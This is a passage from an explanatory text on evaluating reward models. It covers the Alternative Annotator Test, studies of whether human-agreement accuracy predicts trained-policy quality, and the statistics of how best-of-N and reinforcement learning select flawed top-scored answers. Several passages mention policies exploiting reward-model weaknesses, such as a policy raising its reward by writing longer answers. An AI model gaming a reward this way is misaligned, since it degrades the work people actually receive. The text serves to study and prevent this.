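When a reward model replaces human raters, the natural comparison is with the people it replaces. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test that needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the model and the left-out rater each agree with the remaining raters on each item. For preference pairs, agreement is the share of the remaining raters who made the same choice.

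The test then calculates two percentages for each rater. The judge's advantage probability is the share of items on which the judge agrees with the other raters at least as well as the left-out rater does. The rater's advantage probability is the share on which the left-out rater agrees with them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both.

The judge wins against a rater if the data show, with statistical significance, that

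judge's advantage probability > rater's advantage probability − ε

ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the judge being cheaper and faster than a person. With ε = 0, the judge has to be demonstrably better than the rater to win. With ε = 0.1, it can win even if its advantage probability is slightly lower than the rater's, as long as the data rule out a shortfall of 10 points or more. The winning rate is the share of raters the judge beats in this way, and the judge passes the test if this rate is at least 0.5.

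In an invented example, three raters and a reward model judge 100 pairs. The raters all agree on 55 pairs, and the reward model disagrees with them on 7 of these. The raters split 2–1 on the other 45 pairs, and the reward model agrees with the majority on 30. Rater 1 is in the minority on 15 of those 30 pairs, rater 2 on 10 and rater 3 on 5.

The reward model does better than a left-out rater when the model agrees with the other two raters and the left-out rater does not. The left-out rater does better when all three raters agree and the model disagrees with them. On every other pair, the model and the left-out rater do equally well.

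| Left-out rater | Model better | Equal | Rater better | Model's advantage probability | Rater's advantage probability | p-value, ε = 0 | p-value, ε = 0.05 | p-value, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 78 | 7 | 93% | 85% | 0.044 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 10 | 83 | 7 | 93% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 5 | 88 | 7 | 93% | 95% | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.012 |

Because the test makes several related comparisons, Calderon and colleagues recommend a correction that lowers the p-value threshold from the usual 0.05. With three raters, one win requires a p-value below 0.009, two wins require two p-values below 0.018, and three wins require all three below 0.027. The winning rate is therefore 0 with ε = 0, one-third with ε = 0.05, and 1 with ε = 0.10. The same reward model fails or passes depending on ε, so a developer should choose ε before seeing the results and report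 it with them.

The model in this example matches a randomly chosen rater 73% of the time, while the raters match each other only 70% of the time. Replacing one of them with the model may therefore be reasonable, even though 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46, which is only "moderate" by the older standards.

Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing judges by their average advantage probability, which is 93% here. This figure should be read against a baseline, because most of it comes from pairs where the model and the rater do equally well. Judging by coin flip would produce the opposite answer from the unanimous raters on about half of the 55 pairs and still score about 72%.

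The 0.5 criterion, which requires the judge to win against at least half the raters, is also a choice, and Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter level where mistakes have serious consequences. In their experiments with six language models and four prompting techniques, at least one combination passed on nine of ten datasets. A developer who tries this many combinations should retest the chosen one on fresh items, since it may have passed by luck.

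Passing the test is also weaker evidence when the human raters are careless, because the reward model only has to do about as well as one of them. The test can justify replacing a rater with a reward model on items like those tested, but not on rare cases or responses a policy has learned to write for a high score.

### Adequate agreement for each use

The level of agreement that counts as good depends on the use, but a developer can set a defensible requirement for each one. In the table below, a requirement is marked "derived" if it follows from a calculation under stated assumptions, "convention" if it is customary, and "judgement" if it depends on costs and risks.

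| Use | Measure that matters | What a developer can defend as adequate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Agreement with a human ranking, and any favouritism towards particular systems | Enough prompts for a 95% chance of ordering two systems correctly, or 2 × (1.645 / (r × quality gap))² per system, with no favouritism large enough to reverse the order | Number of prompts: derived. 95%: convention. Smallest gap worth detecting: judgement |
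| Filtering data | Agreement across prompts, and human ratings of the responses kept | Clearly better ratings than for a random selection of the same size. If the model replaces raters, a winning rate of at least 0.5 | Size of improvement and ε: judgement. 0.5: convention |
| Best-of-N | Agreement within prompts, on the current policy's responses | A gain in human ratings that justifies the cost of N samples. With normally distributed scores, the gain is about r times that of a perfect selector | Gain: derived. Acceptable cost: judgement |
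| Training | Agreement within prompts and calibration of score gaps, on the current policy's responses | Agreement close to the human ceiling before training, and fresh human judgments that keep improving as the reward rises. No accuracy figure is enough by itself | Ceiling: derived from human agreement. How close is enough, and how often to recheck: judgement |

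## Whether agreement with humans predicts a better trained model

Developers care about a reward model's agreement with human judgments mainly because they expect it to lead to a better policy. The direct test is to train a policy with each candidate reward model and have people compare the results, but this is too expensive to do routinely. Several research groups have run this test, or something close to it, to find out whether agreement scores can replace it.

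### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran such an experiment for PPE, with human judges. They used each of nine well-known reward models from 2024 to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored these responses, and the researchers paired its top-ranked response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one drawn at random.

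They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. DPO never scores new responses during training, so the nine policies differed only in which responses the reward models had picked.

Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of these policies and some unmodified Llama models. The votes gave each policy a score on an Elo-like scale, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The untrained model scored 1178.

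| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Spearman's rho, chatbot ranking | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
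| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The best policy would beat the untrained model in about 55% of comparisons. Four policies ended slightly below the untrained model, though by less than the margin of error.

Pairwise accuracy predicted these results better than any other measure, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.77. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau for the chatbot ranking were almost uncorrelated with the results. The team suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose one for comparing chatbots, in a blog post about the benchmark titled *Preference Proxy Evaluations*.

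Frick and colleagues also put the scores for domains such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts on a common scale, then summarised each reward model by a score near the bottom of its range instead of its average. This raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. That is plausible, but with nine reward models the increase is too small to confirm it.

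The experiment's main weakness is its small number of reward models. With only nine, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The accuracies in the table correlate at 0.71 with the policies' scores, but the correlation falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which belong to the same family. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures across many domains, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck. More votes would hardly help, since the existing votes already separate the best policies from the worst.

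Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. The researchers had chosen reward models that did well on that benchmark, so their scores varied little. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that a low RewardBench score predicts a better trained model.

### Best-of-N is easier to predict than reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* tested far more reward models, but judged the results by benchmark tasks instead of human votes. For best-of-N, the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The paper deliberately used a weak policy, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice among 16 mattered less. The correlation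 may therefore be lower for strong policies.

They also used 17 of their reward models to train the same policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below cover different tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
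|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as the policy, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same origin, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different origin | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, benchmark scores span 19 points but PPO results span only about one. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score in the group produced a slightly better policy (60.2) than the one with the highest (59.8). The PPO results may be so close partly because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, which hides any later decline.

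Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three trained on reversed labels, it is −0.72. The benchmark is good at identifying terrible reward models, but a developer who used it to choose among the other 14 would have picked the one that gave the worst policy.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-N and PPO under more controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. They then treated each model in turn as true human preference and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much true reward the policy gained when optimized against the substitute, as a share of what it gained when optimized against the true reward.

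Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Even among substitutes with similar accuracy, the true reward levelled off for some and fell for others as best-of-N drew more samples.

Changing the test set made a modest difference. With five responses per prompt instead of two, the correlation for PPO rose from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the measure. PPO results were easiest to predict from pairs of a top and a middling response, and best-of-N results from pairs of a middling and a poor one. This makes sense because PPO had pushed the policy further towards high-scoring responses. Expected calibration error barely predicted the results of either method, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

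These conditions favour accuracy as a predictor because reversed labels create mostly random errors, whereas real reward models also make systematic ones, such as scoring long answers too highly.

### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

The last row of the *RewardBench 2* table is the most surprising. Its three reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy is from the Tulu family, which shares the same base model but had different later training. These three have the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results of the 17 reward models, yet PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for the first group. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

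These reward models did best on the best-of-16 test, which used responses from the policy that PPO started with. The problem therefore cannot be that they judge the policy's own responses less accurately than the other models' responses in the benchmark. It may lie in the size of the gaps between their scores or in how they judge the new responses that appear as training changes the policy, but *RewardBench 2* does not establish which.

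The results for the two reward models trained on different prompts are less puzzling, since those models also did relatively badly in best-of-16. PPE's accuracy on human votes does not reflect either kind of mismatch. Two of the 17 reward models scored 63.5% on that measure, but PPO reached 59.5 with the one that shared the policy's origin and 56.4 with the other.

Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on the policy's own responses did not consistently improve predictions, but all their reward models started from the same model as the policy. They therefore could not have detected a problem that arises only when the starting models differ. Sharing a starting model may also matter less for DPO on fixed responses. In PPE's experiment, the third-best policy was a Llama model trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which is not based on Llama.

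*RewardBench 2* advises developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. The evidence comes from one policy and three reward models whose origin differs from the policy's, so the size of the effect in other settings is unknown.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why the most accurate reward model may not train the best policy. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the rest. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable parameter, the push on a response is

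probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the training updates are small and the policy barely changes. Reward variance measures how spread out these scores are. It is the average squared difference between each response's score and the mean score, over the policy's responses to a prompt. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still have almost no reward variance.

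In an invented example, a policy generates responses A, B and C a third of the time each, and almost never generates D. Two reward models both give scores that span the full range from −1 to 1.

| Response | Human rating | Accurate model's score | Less accurate model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The accurate model orders all six pairs correctly, but it uses most of its range to separate D from the rest. Its reward variance for this policy is 0.007. The other model puts B and C in the wrong order, and its variance is 0.24.

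Suppose one training step multiplies each probability by exp(score − average score) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With the accurate model, the probability of A rises from 33% to 37%, and the average human rating rises from 2.00 to 2.07. With the less accurate model, the probability of A rises to 54% and the average rating to 2.24. The error over B and C has little effect because A gains so much probability.

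Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to 1/(reward variance)^(1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times as long. The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no single reward model is best for every policy.

Multiplying all the scores by ten would also raise the variance, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which would remove the accurate model's disadvantage in the invented example but would also magnify small gaps that are only noise. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO.

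The main experiment used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained other models to imitate it. The imitations differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. The researchers also made a compressed copy of the true reward, which kept the order of its scores but shrank the gaps between them.

| | All training pairs from the policy | Half | None | Compressed copy |
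|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 66% | 64% | 59% | 100% |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | 63% | 76% | 76% | 100% |

The compressed copy raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imitation of the true reward worked better than the true reward. The reward model trained without any pairs from the policy looked as good as any imitation when tested on other models' responses, but it worked poorly in training.

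After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the researchers built one of them to be accurate but slow, which lowers the correlation for accuracy. The experiment shows that low variance can outweigh high accuracy, but not how often this happens with ordinary reward models.

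Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the imitations, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. When the researchers tried four public reward models on several policies, the one with the highest variance increased its own score the most but did not increase the true reward the most, because it was inaccurate. For best-of-N, variance is irrelevant and a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

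*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies ranking errors by their effect on training. Some are harmless, like the swap of B and C above, and some even help. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, accuracy measures that account for how harmful each error is usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Recent tests on similar reward models

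*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a policy that did better on ArenaHard, an automatic chatbot benchmark. The size of the reward model mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. When the reward model had 72 billion parameters, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition.

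*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy correlated with the performance of the trained policies at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95 on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. The reward models' accuracies on that benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. The result still suggests that a reward model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and that this matters in training.

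In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Both answers in each of the 2,830 pairs are of good general quality, but only one meets the user's stated needs. They used six reward models for best-of-16 and PPO with a very small policy, and a language model judged the results against each user's needs. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judged results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

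Ma and colleagues describe the relationship as strong, and it is stronger than for the two older benchmarks they tested. But with six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Ma and colleagues note that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs per domain. That makes the individual accuracies precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six reward models.

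One reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, accounts for much of the weakness in the correlations. It was the least accurate of the six, at 54%, but came second in both best-of-N and PPO. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Two of the six PPO runs left the policy worse than before training, including one with a reward model that was 66% accurate.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Reward models | Use of the scores | Judge of the outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
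|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human voters | Up to 0.77 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 | Best-of-16 | Benchmark tasks | 0.87 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 17 | PPO | Benchmark tasks | 0.72, or −0.72 without the worst three |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning, one pass | Another reward model | −0.28 |
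| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language model | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Language model | 0.37 |

The figures mix Pearson and Spearman correlations, but that explains only a small part of the differences between experiments. One cause is the range of reward models tested. Including very bad ones produces a high correlation, just as mixing good and terrible answers does. Developers usually choose among reward models that are all fairly good, so the low correlations are more relevant to them.

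Another cause is how training uses the scores. Unlike best-of-N and PPE's version of DPO, PPO depends on the gaps between scores, and it keeps applying the reward model to new responses that no earlier test covered. *RewardBench 2* and Wen and colleagues' study both found lower correlations for PPO, which fits this explanation. Ma and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but with six reward models, chance could easily have produced it.

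Benchmark tasks mostly measure correctness, while human voters also respond to style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the policies' scores for style, those scores correlated slightly less with accuracy on human votes.

The experiments support using accuracy to rule out bad reward models and to choose among the rest for best-of-N, but not to pick one for reinforcement learning just because it is a few points more accurate. For that choice, a developer can first measure accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own responses, which takes few resources, then do short training runs with the remaining candidates and have people compare the resulting policies.

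## Why a high average says little about the highest-scored answers

A reward model can agree well with people on a test set and still lead best-of-N or training to bad responses. One reason is that common cases outweigh rare ones in an average, so failures on the rare ones barely lower it. Another is that best-of-N and training favor the responses with the highest scores, and an ordinary test set contains few of those.

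### Dilution and selection

Suppose 97% of the pairs in a test set are routine, and the reward model orders 80% of them correctly. The other 3% are edge cases, and it orders only 40% of those correctly, which is worse than guessing. Its overall accuracy is

0.97 × 80% + 0.03 × 40% = 78.8%

If the model were also 80% accurate on the edge cases, its total accuracy would be 80%. Its failure on those cases therefore lowers the total by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error unless the test set has more than about 4,000 pairs.

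If the reward model only scored what users happened to send, the harm would stay in proportion to the 3%. Selecting the highest-scored of many responses removes that limit. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every response without the flaw. Best-of-16 then returns a flawed response 1.6% of the time, best-of-64 6%, and best-of-1,000 63%.

Reinforcement learning can make the same flaw even more common. If 0.1% of the starting policy's responses have the flaw, the flaw adds 7 points to the reward, and the KL penalty has β = 1, then 52% of responses will have the flaw under the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty.

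### When more samples always help

Selection does no damage if scores and true quality have a joint normal distribution. Measure both in standard deviations from the average for the prompt, and let r be their correlation. Responses with a score of s then have an average quality of r × s, so

gain in quality from best-of-N = r × E[highest of N standard normal values]

The expected highest value is 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64. With r = 0.5, best-of-16 therefore improves quality by 0.88 standard deviations, and best-of-64 by 1.17. The chosen response is on average less good than its score suggests, since a score of 1.77 corresponds to an average quality of 0.88. But quality keeps rising with N, and a correlation measured on an ordinary sample predicts the size of the gain.

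This prediction assumes that score and quality are related in the same way at the top of the range as in the middle. Correlation and pairwise accuracy depend mostly on answers in the middle, so they cannot confirm this assumption.

### How best-of-N reads the top of the ranking

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Let u be the share of possible responses to a prompt that score lower than a given response, so that u = 0.99 marks the start of the top 1%. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the responses at that position. The average quality of the response that best-of-N returns is then

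V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

The highest-scored of N samples falls below position u only if all N samples do, which happens with probability u^N. The derivative of this probability with respect to u, N × u^(N−1), is the weight best-of-N puts on each position. When N = 1, every position has equal weight, so V(1) is the plain average. As N grows, the weight shifts toward the top positions.

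Suppose quality means being correct, and for one reward model Q(u) = 0.4 + 0.4u, so the chance of a correct answer rises steadily from 40% for the lowest-scored responses to 80% for the highest. Now suppose a second reward model has the same curve except in the top 1%, where only 20% of responses are correct.

| N | Share of choices from the top 1% | Correct, sound reward model | Correct, faulty top 1% |
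|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 4% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| 8 | 8% | 75.6% | 70.9% |
| 16 | 15% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| 64 | 47% | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 92% | 79.8% | 24.5% |

With the faulty model, best-of-n results peak at about eight samples, and by 64 they are worse than choosing at random. Its accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response is only 1.3 points below the sound model's (62.6% against 63.9%), but its best-of-64 result is 28 points lower.

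Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve can turn downward only if Q does, and that it never has more turns than Q. An extra sample changes the outcome only when it outscores the current best, so its value depends on how Q changes between the two samples' positions. The effect of adding a 17th sample depends mainly on Q around the 94th percentile, and the effect of adding a 257th depends mainly on Q around the 99.6th.

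A trial with few samples is therefore weak evidence about results at a larger N. If two reward models differ only on the top 1 in 10,000 responses, their best-of-16 results differ by at most 0.16 percentage points, but their best-of-10,000 results could differ by 63 points. For this reason, Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve past the number of responses tested.

### Three kinds of error

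Whether Q keeps rising depends on the errors in the scores. Gui and colleagues begin with a model in which score = quality + error, quality has a fixed maximum, and the error is independent of quality. A very high score can then come from high quality or from a large error, and which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of all responses are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. A response with a score of 5 is either good with an error of 4 or bad with an error of 5. The table gives the chance that a response is good under three distributions of error, each with a scale of 1. Student's t is a family of bell-shaped distributions with heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian (normal) distribution.

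| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. Bad responses therefore almost disappear from the highest-scored answers, and best-of-N keeps improving slowly as N grows.

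With Laplace errors, each extra unit of size makes an error rarer by the same factor, about 2.7 here. The chance that a response is good therefore levels off at 73% as its score rises, so best-of-N reaches a plateau.

With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99. An extreme score then carries almost no information about quality, and Q falls back to the average for all responses. As N grows, best-of-N improves at first and then drifts back towards the result of a random choice. For the Student's t errors in the table, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11.

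Even rare heavy-tailed errors can make a reward model's highest scores unreliable. If its errors are usually Gaussian but one response in 10,000 gets a heavy-tailed error, the very highest scores eventually come from those rare errors. Making them rarer delays the resulting decline in answer quality but doesn't prevent it.

### Noisier scores for bad responses

Gaussian errors are safe only if they are about equally large for good and bad responses. Suppose that good responses have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad responses have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. If the two kinds are equally common, 67% of the responses with a score of 2 are good. That share falls to 14% at a score of 4 and to under 2% at 5. The highest-scored responses are mostly bad because the scores of bad responses vary more, even though they are lower on average.

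In this case best-of-N can do worse than random choice, whereas in the heavy-tailed case it only falls to that level. Gui and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, it selects answers from whichever quality level has the noisiest scores, even if that level is the worst.

Real reward models may well score bad answers more erratically than good ones. A model trained mostly on competent answers is trained on few examples of each way an answer can go wrong.

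Gui and colleagues simulated this case at six levels of correlation between score and quality, with up to 512 samples. At a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at 4 samples and then fell by 1.94 standard deviations, ending lower than with random choice. At a correlation of 0.8, it peaked at 32 samples and then fell by 0.60 standard deviations.

The reward model in that last simulation ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly. If reward and true quality instead follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, accuracy is about 80%, but the expected quality of the best-of-N answer never declines as N grows. A developer comparing the two models by accuracy alone would choose the first, even though it failed under best-of-N selection.

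### Correlation and the point of failure

In these simulations, the failure occurred at a larger N when the correlation was higher. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the noisier scores for bad responses caused no clear decline within 512 samples, although the theory predicts one eventually.

The simulations with independent errors followed the same pattern. Four heavy-tailed distributions produced a clear decline at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.95, while Gaussian errors never produced one. With the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the drop after it from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

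A higher correlation means smaller errors overall, so error outweighs quality only further up the ranking. But shrinking all the errors by the same factor does not change the shape of their distribution, which determines whether quality eventually declines as scores rise. A higher correlation can therefore move that decline further up the ranking, but it does not rule it out.

A developer may only need to know where the decline starts. Someone who never draws more than 16 samples has no reason to worry about a decline that starts at 128. Knowing this is less likely to be enough for training, which can push a policy well beyond what best-of-16 would select.

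### Six bad tails in 65 tests

To see how often this happens with real reward models, Gui and colleagues used PPE's program-checked test, which has 32 responses to each prompt. The responses come from four language models, and the five sets of tasks cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and following instructions. Pairing each set with each of 13 reward models gives 65 combinations.

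Their tail statistic is the share of correct responses among the four highest-scored for each prompt, minus the share among all 32, averaged over prompts. A negative result means that the four highest-scored responses are correct less often, on average, than responses drawn at random.

The statistic was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all of them on a set of Python programming problems called MBPP+.

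| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy on MBPP+ | Best N | Fall in correctness from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

A best N of 1 means that any use of the reward model made the results worse. All six models were close to guessing or worse on this task, so these results don't show a model with good overall accuracy failing on its highest-scored answers. They do show how an overall average can dilute a weakness in one area. The Skywork model in the table had 62.4% agreement with human votes, the third-highest of the nine reward models in PPE's training experiment, and that figure didn't reveal its problem with code.

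All six negative results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the highest-scored eighth was 13 points better than average on programs by Llama 3 8B and 13 points worse on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A developer who tests a reward model on another policy's responses could therefore mistake a negative result for a positive one, or the reverse.

A separate experiment examined higher-ranked answers, using four reward models to score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the models received the question and answer in their usual format, none showed a statistically clear decline in correctness. Tulu-3 8B did fail when it received only the answer, presented as if the user had written it. Its best N dropped to 4, and correctness fell by 6 points by N = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual format did not produce a clear decline,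 so the missing question alone does not explain the failure. A mistake in formatting the inputs may be enough to make the highest-scored answers less reliable.

### Using the tail statistic to cap N

Gui and colleagues also used the tail statistic to decide when to limit N. They split the prompts for each combination into two halves. If the statistic was negative on one half, they found the best N up to 32 on that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise they kept N at 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

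Across all 65 combinations, the cap raised correctness by an average of 0.85 points over best-of-32. On the six with a negative tail, it raised correctness by 9.2 points. A softer rule, which draws one of the 32 responses at random but favours those ranked higher, gained nearly the same amount on those six.

Pairwise accuracy would have picked out nearly the same cases as the tail statistic. A cap clearly helped in nine of the 130 half-tests. The researchers measured how well each statistic predicted these nine using AUC, the chance that a statistic ranks a random one of the nine as riskier than a random one of the other 121. The tail statistic reached 0.983 and pairwise accuracy 0.972, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With only nine positive cases, the comparison could not have detected a modest advantage for either.

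The results support checking accuracy separately on each task before trying anything more elaborate. The tail statistic shows roughly which values of N are at risk, because best-of-8 mostly selects from the top eighth of responses. Neither measure covers the top 1% in this data, because 32 responses per prompt are too few.

The statistic also requires correct labels. The researchers tried to avoid checking answers by measuring only how far the highest scores spread out, but this measure had an AUC of 0.355, which is worse than guessing. A long tail of high scores is harmless if good responses produce it.

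### Correct and incorrect answers in competition

When every answer is either correct or incorrect, best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scored correct answer beats the highest-scored incorrect one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) use this to estimate when drawing more samples starts to lower the success rate, in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers are normal with μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n normal values is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. With few samples the means decide the contest, and with many samples the standard deviations do. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the larger spread, accuracy rises and later falls. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover point:

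n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Yano and colleagues report the means and variances needed to work this out for real reward models. On grade-school mathematics problems answered by Llama 3 8B, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave correct answers a mean score of 6.4 with a variance of 2.2, and incorrect answers a mean of 2.5 with a variance of 7.5. The standard deviations are 1.48 and 2.74, so

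n* = exp( 3.9² / (2 × 1.26²) ) ≈ 125

The same calculation for the same reward model and language model gives about 25,000 on harder problems from the MATH dataset, so the turnover can differ by a factor of 200 between two kinds of math problems.

These estimates are good only to an order of magnitude, so they are too rough to copy as settings. The formula leaves out how common correct answers are, real scores are somewhat skewed, and the exponential magnifies small errors. If the gap between the means were 10% larger, the estimate would rise from 125 to about 340.

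Yano and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a language model. In about 71% of pairings, correct answers had the higher mean score and incorrect answers had the larger spread, a combination that should eventually make accuracy fall as the number of samples grows. But overall accuracy mostly kept rising up to 8,192 samples. With the same Skywork model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192. One likely reason is that accuracy often starts to fall only beyond the number of samples people use.

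On the problems where more samples reduced accuracy, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% over the same range. The average also hid this drop because accuracy rose on most problems, which is another example of dilution.

The researchers also propose a way to stop sampling early without knowing which answers are correct. Their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for a problem, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stops once the number of samples passes the estimated n*. That assumption was wrong in 11% of cases.

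With the Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 samples, early stopping cut computation by 28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On the problems where drawing more samples lowered accuracy, early stopping raised it from 4.9% to 8.6%. That recovered only about a third of the loss, so stopping at 32 samples would have been better for those problems.

### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning can make responses common that best-of-N would almost never encounter.

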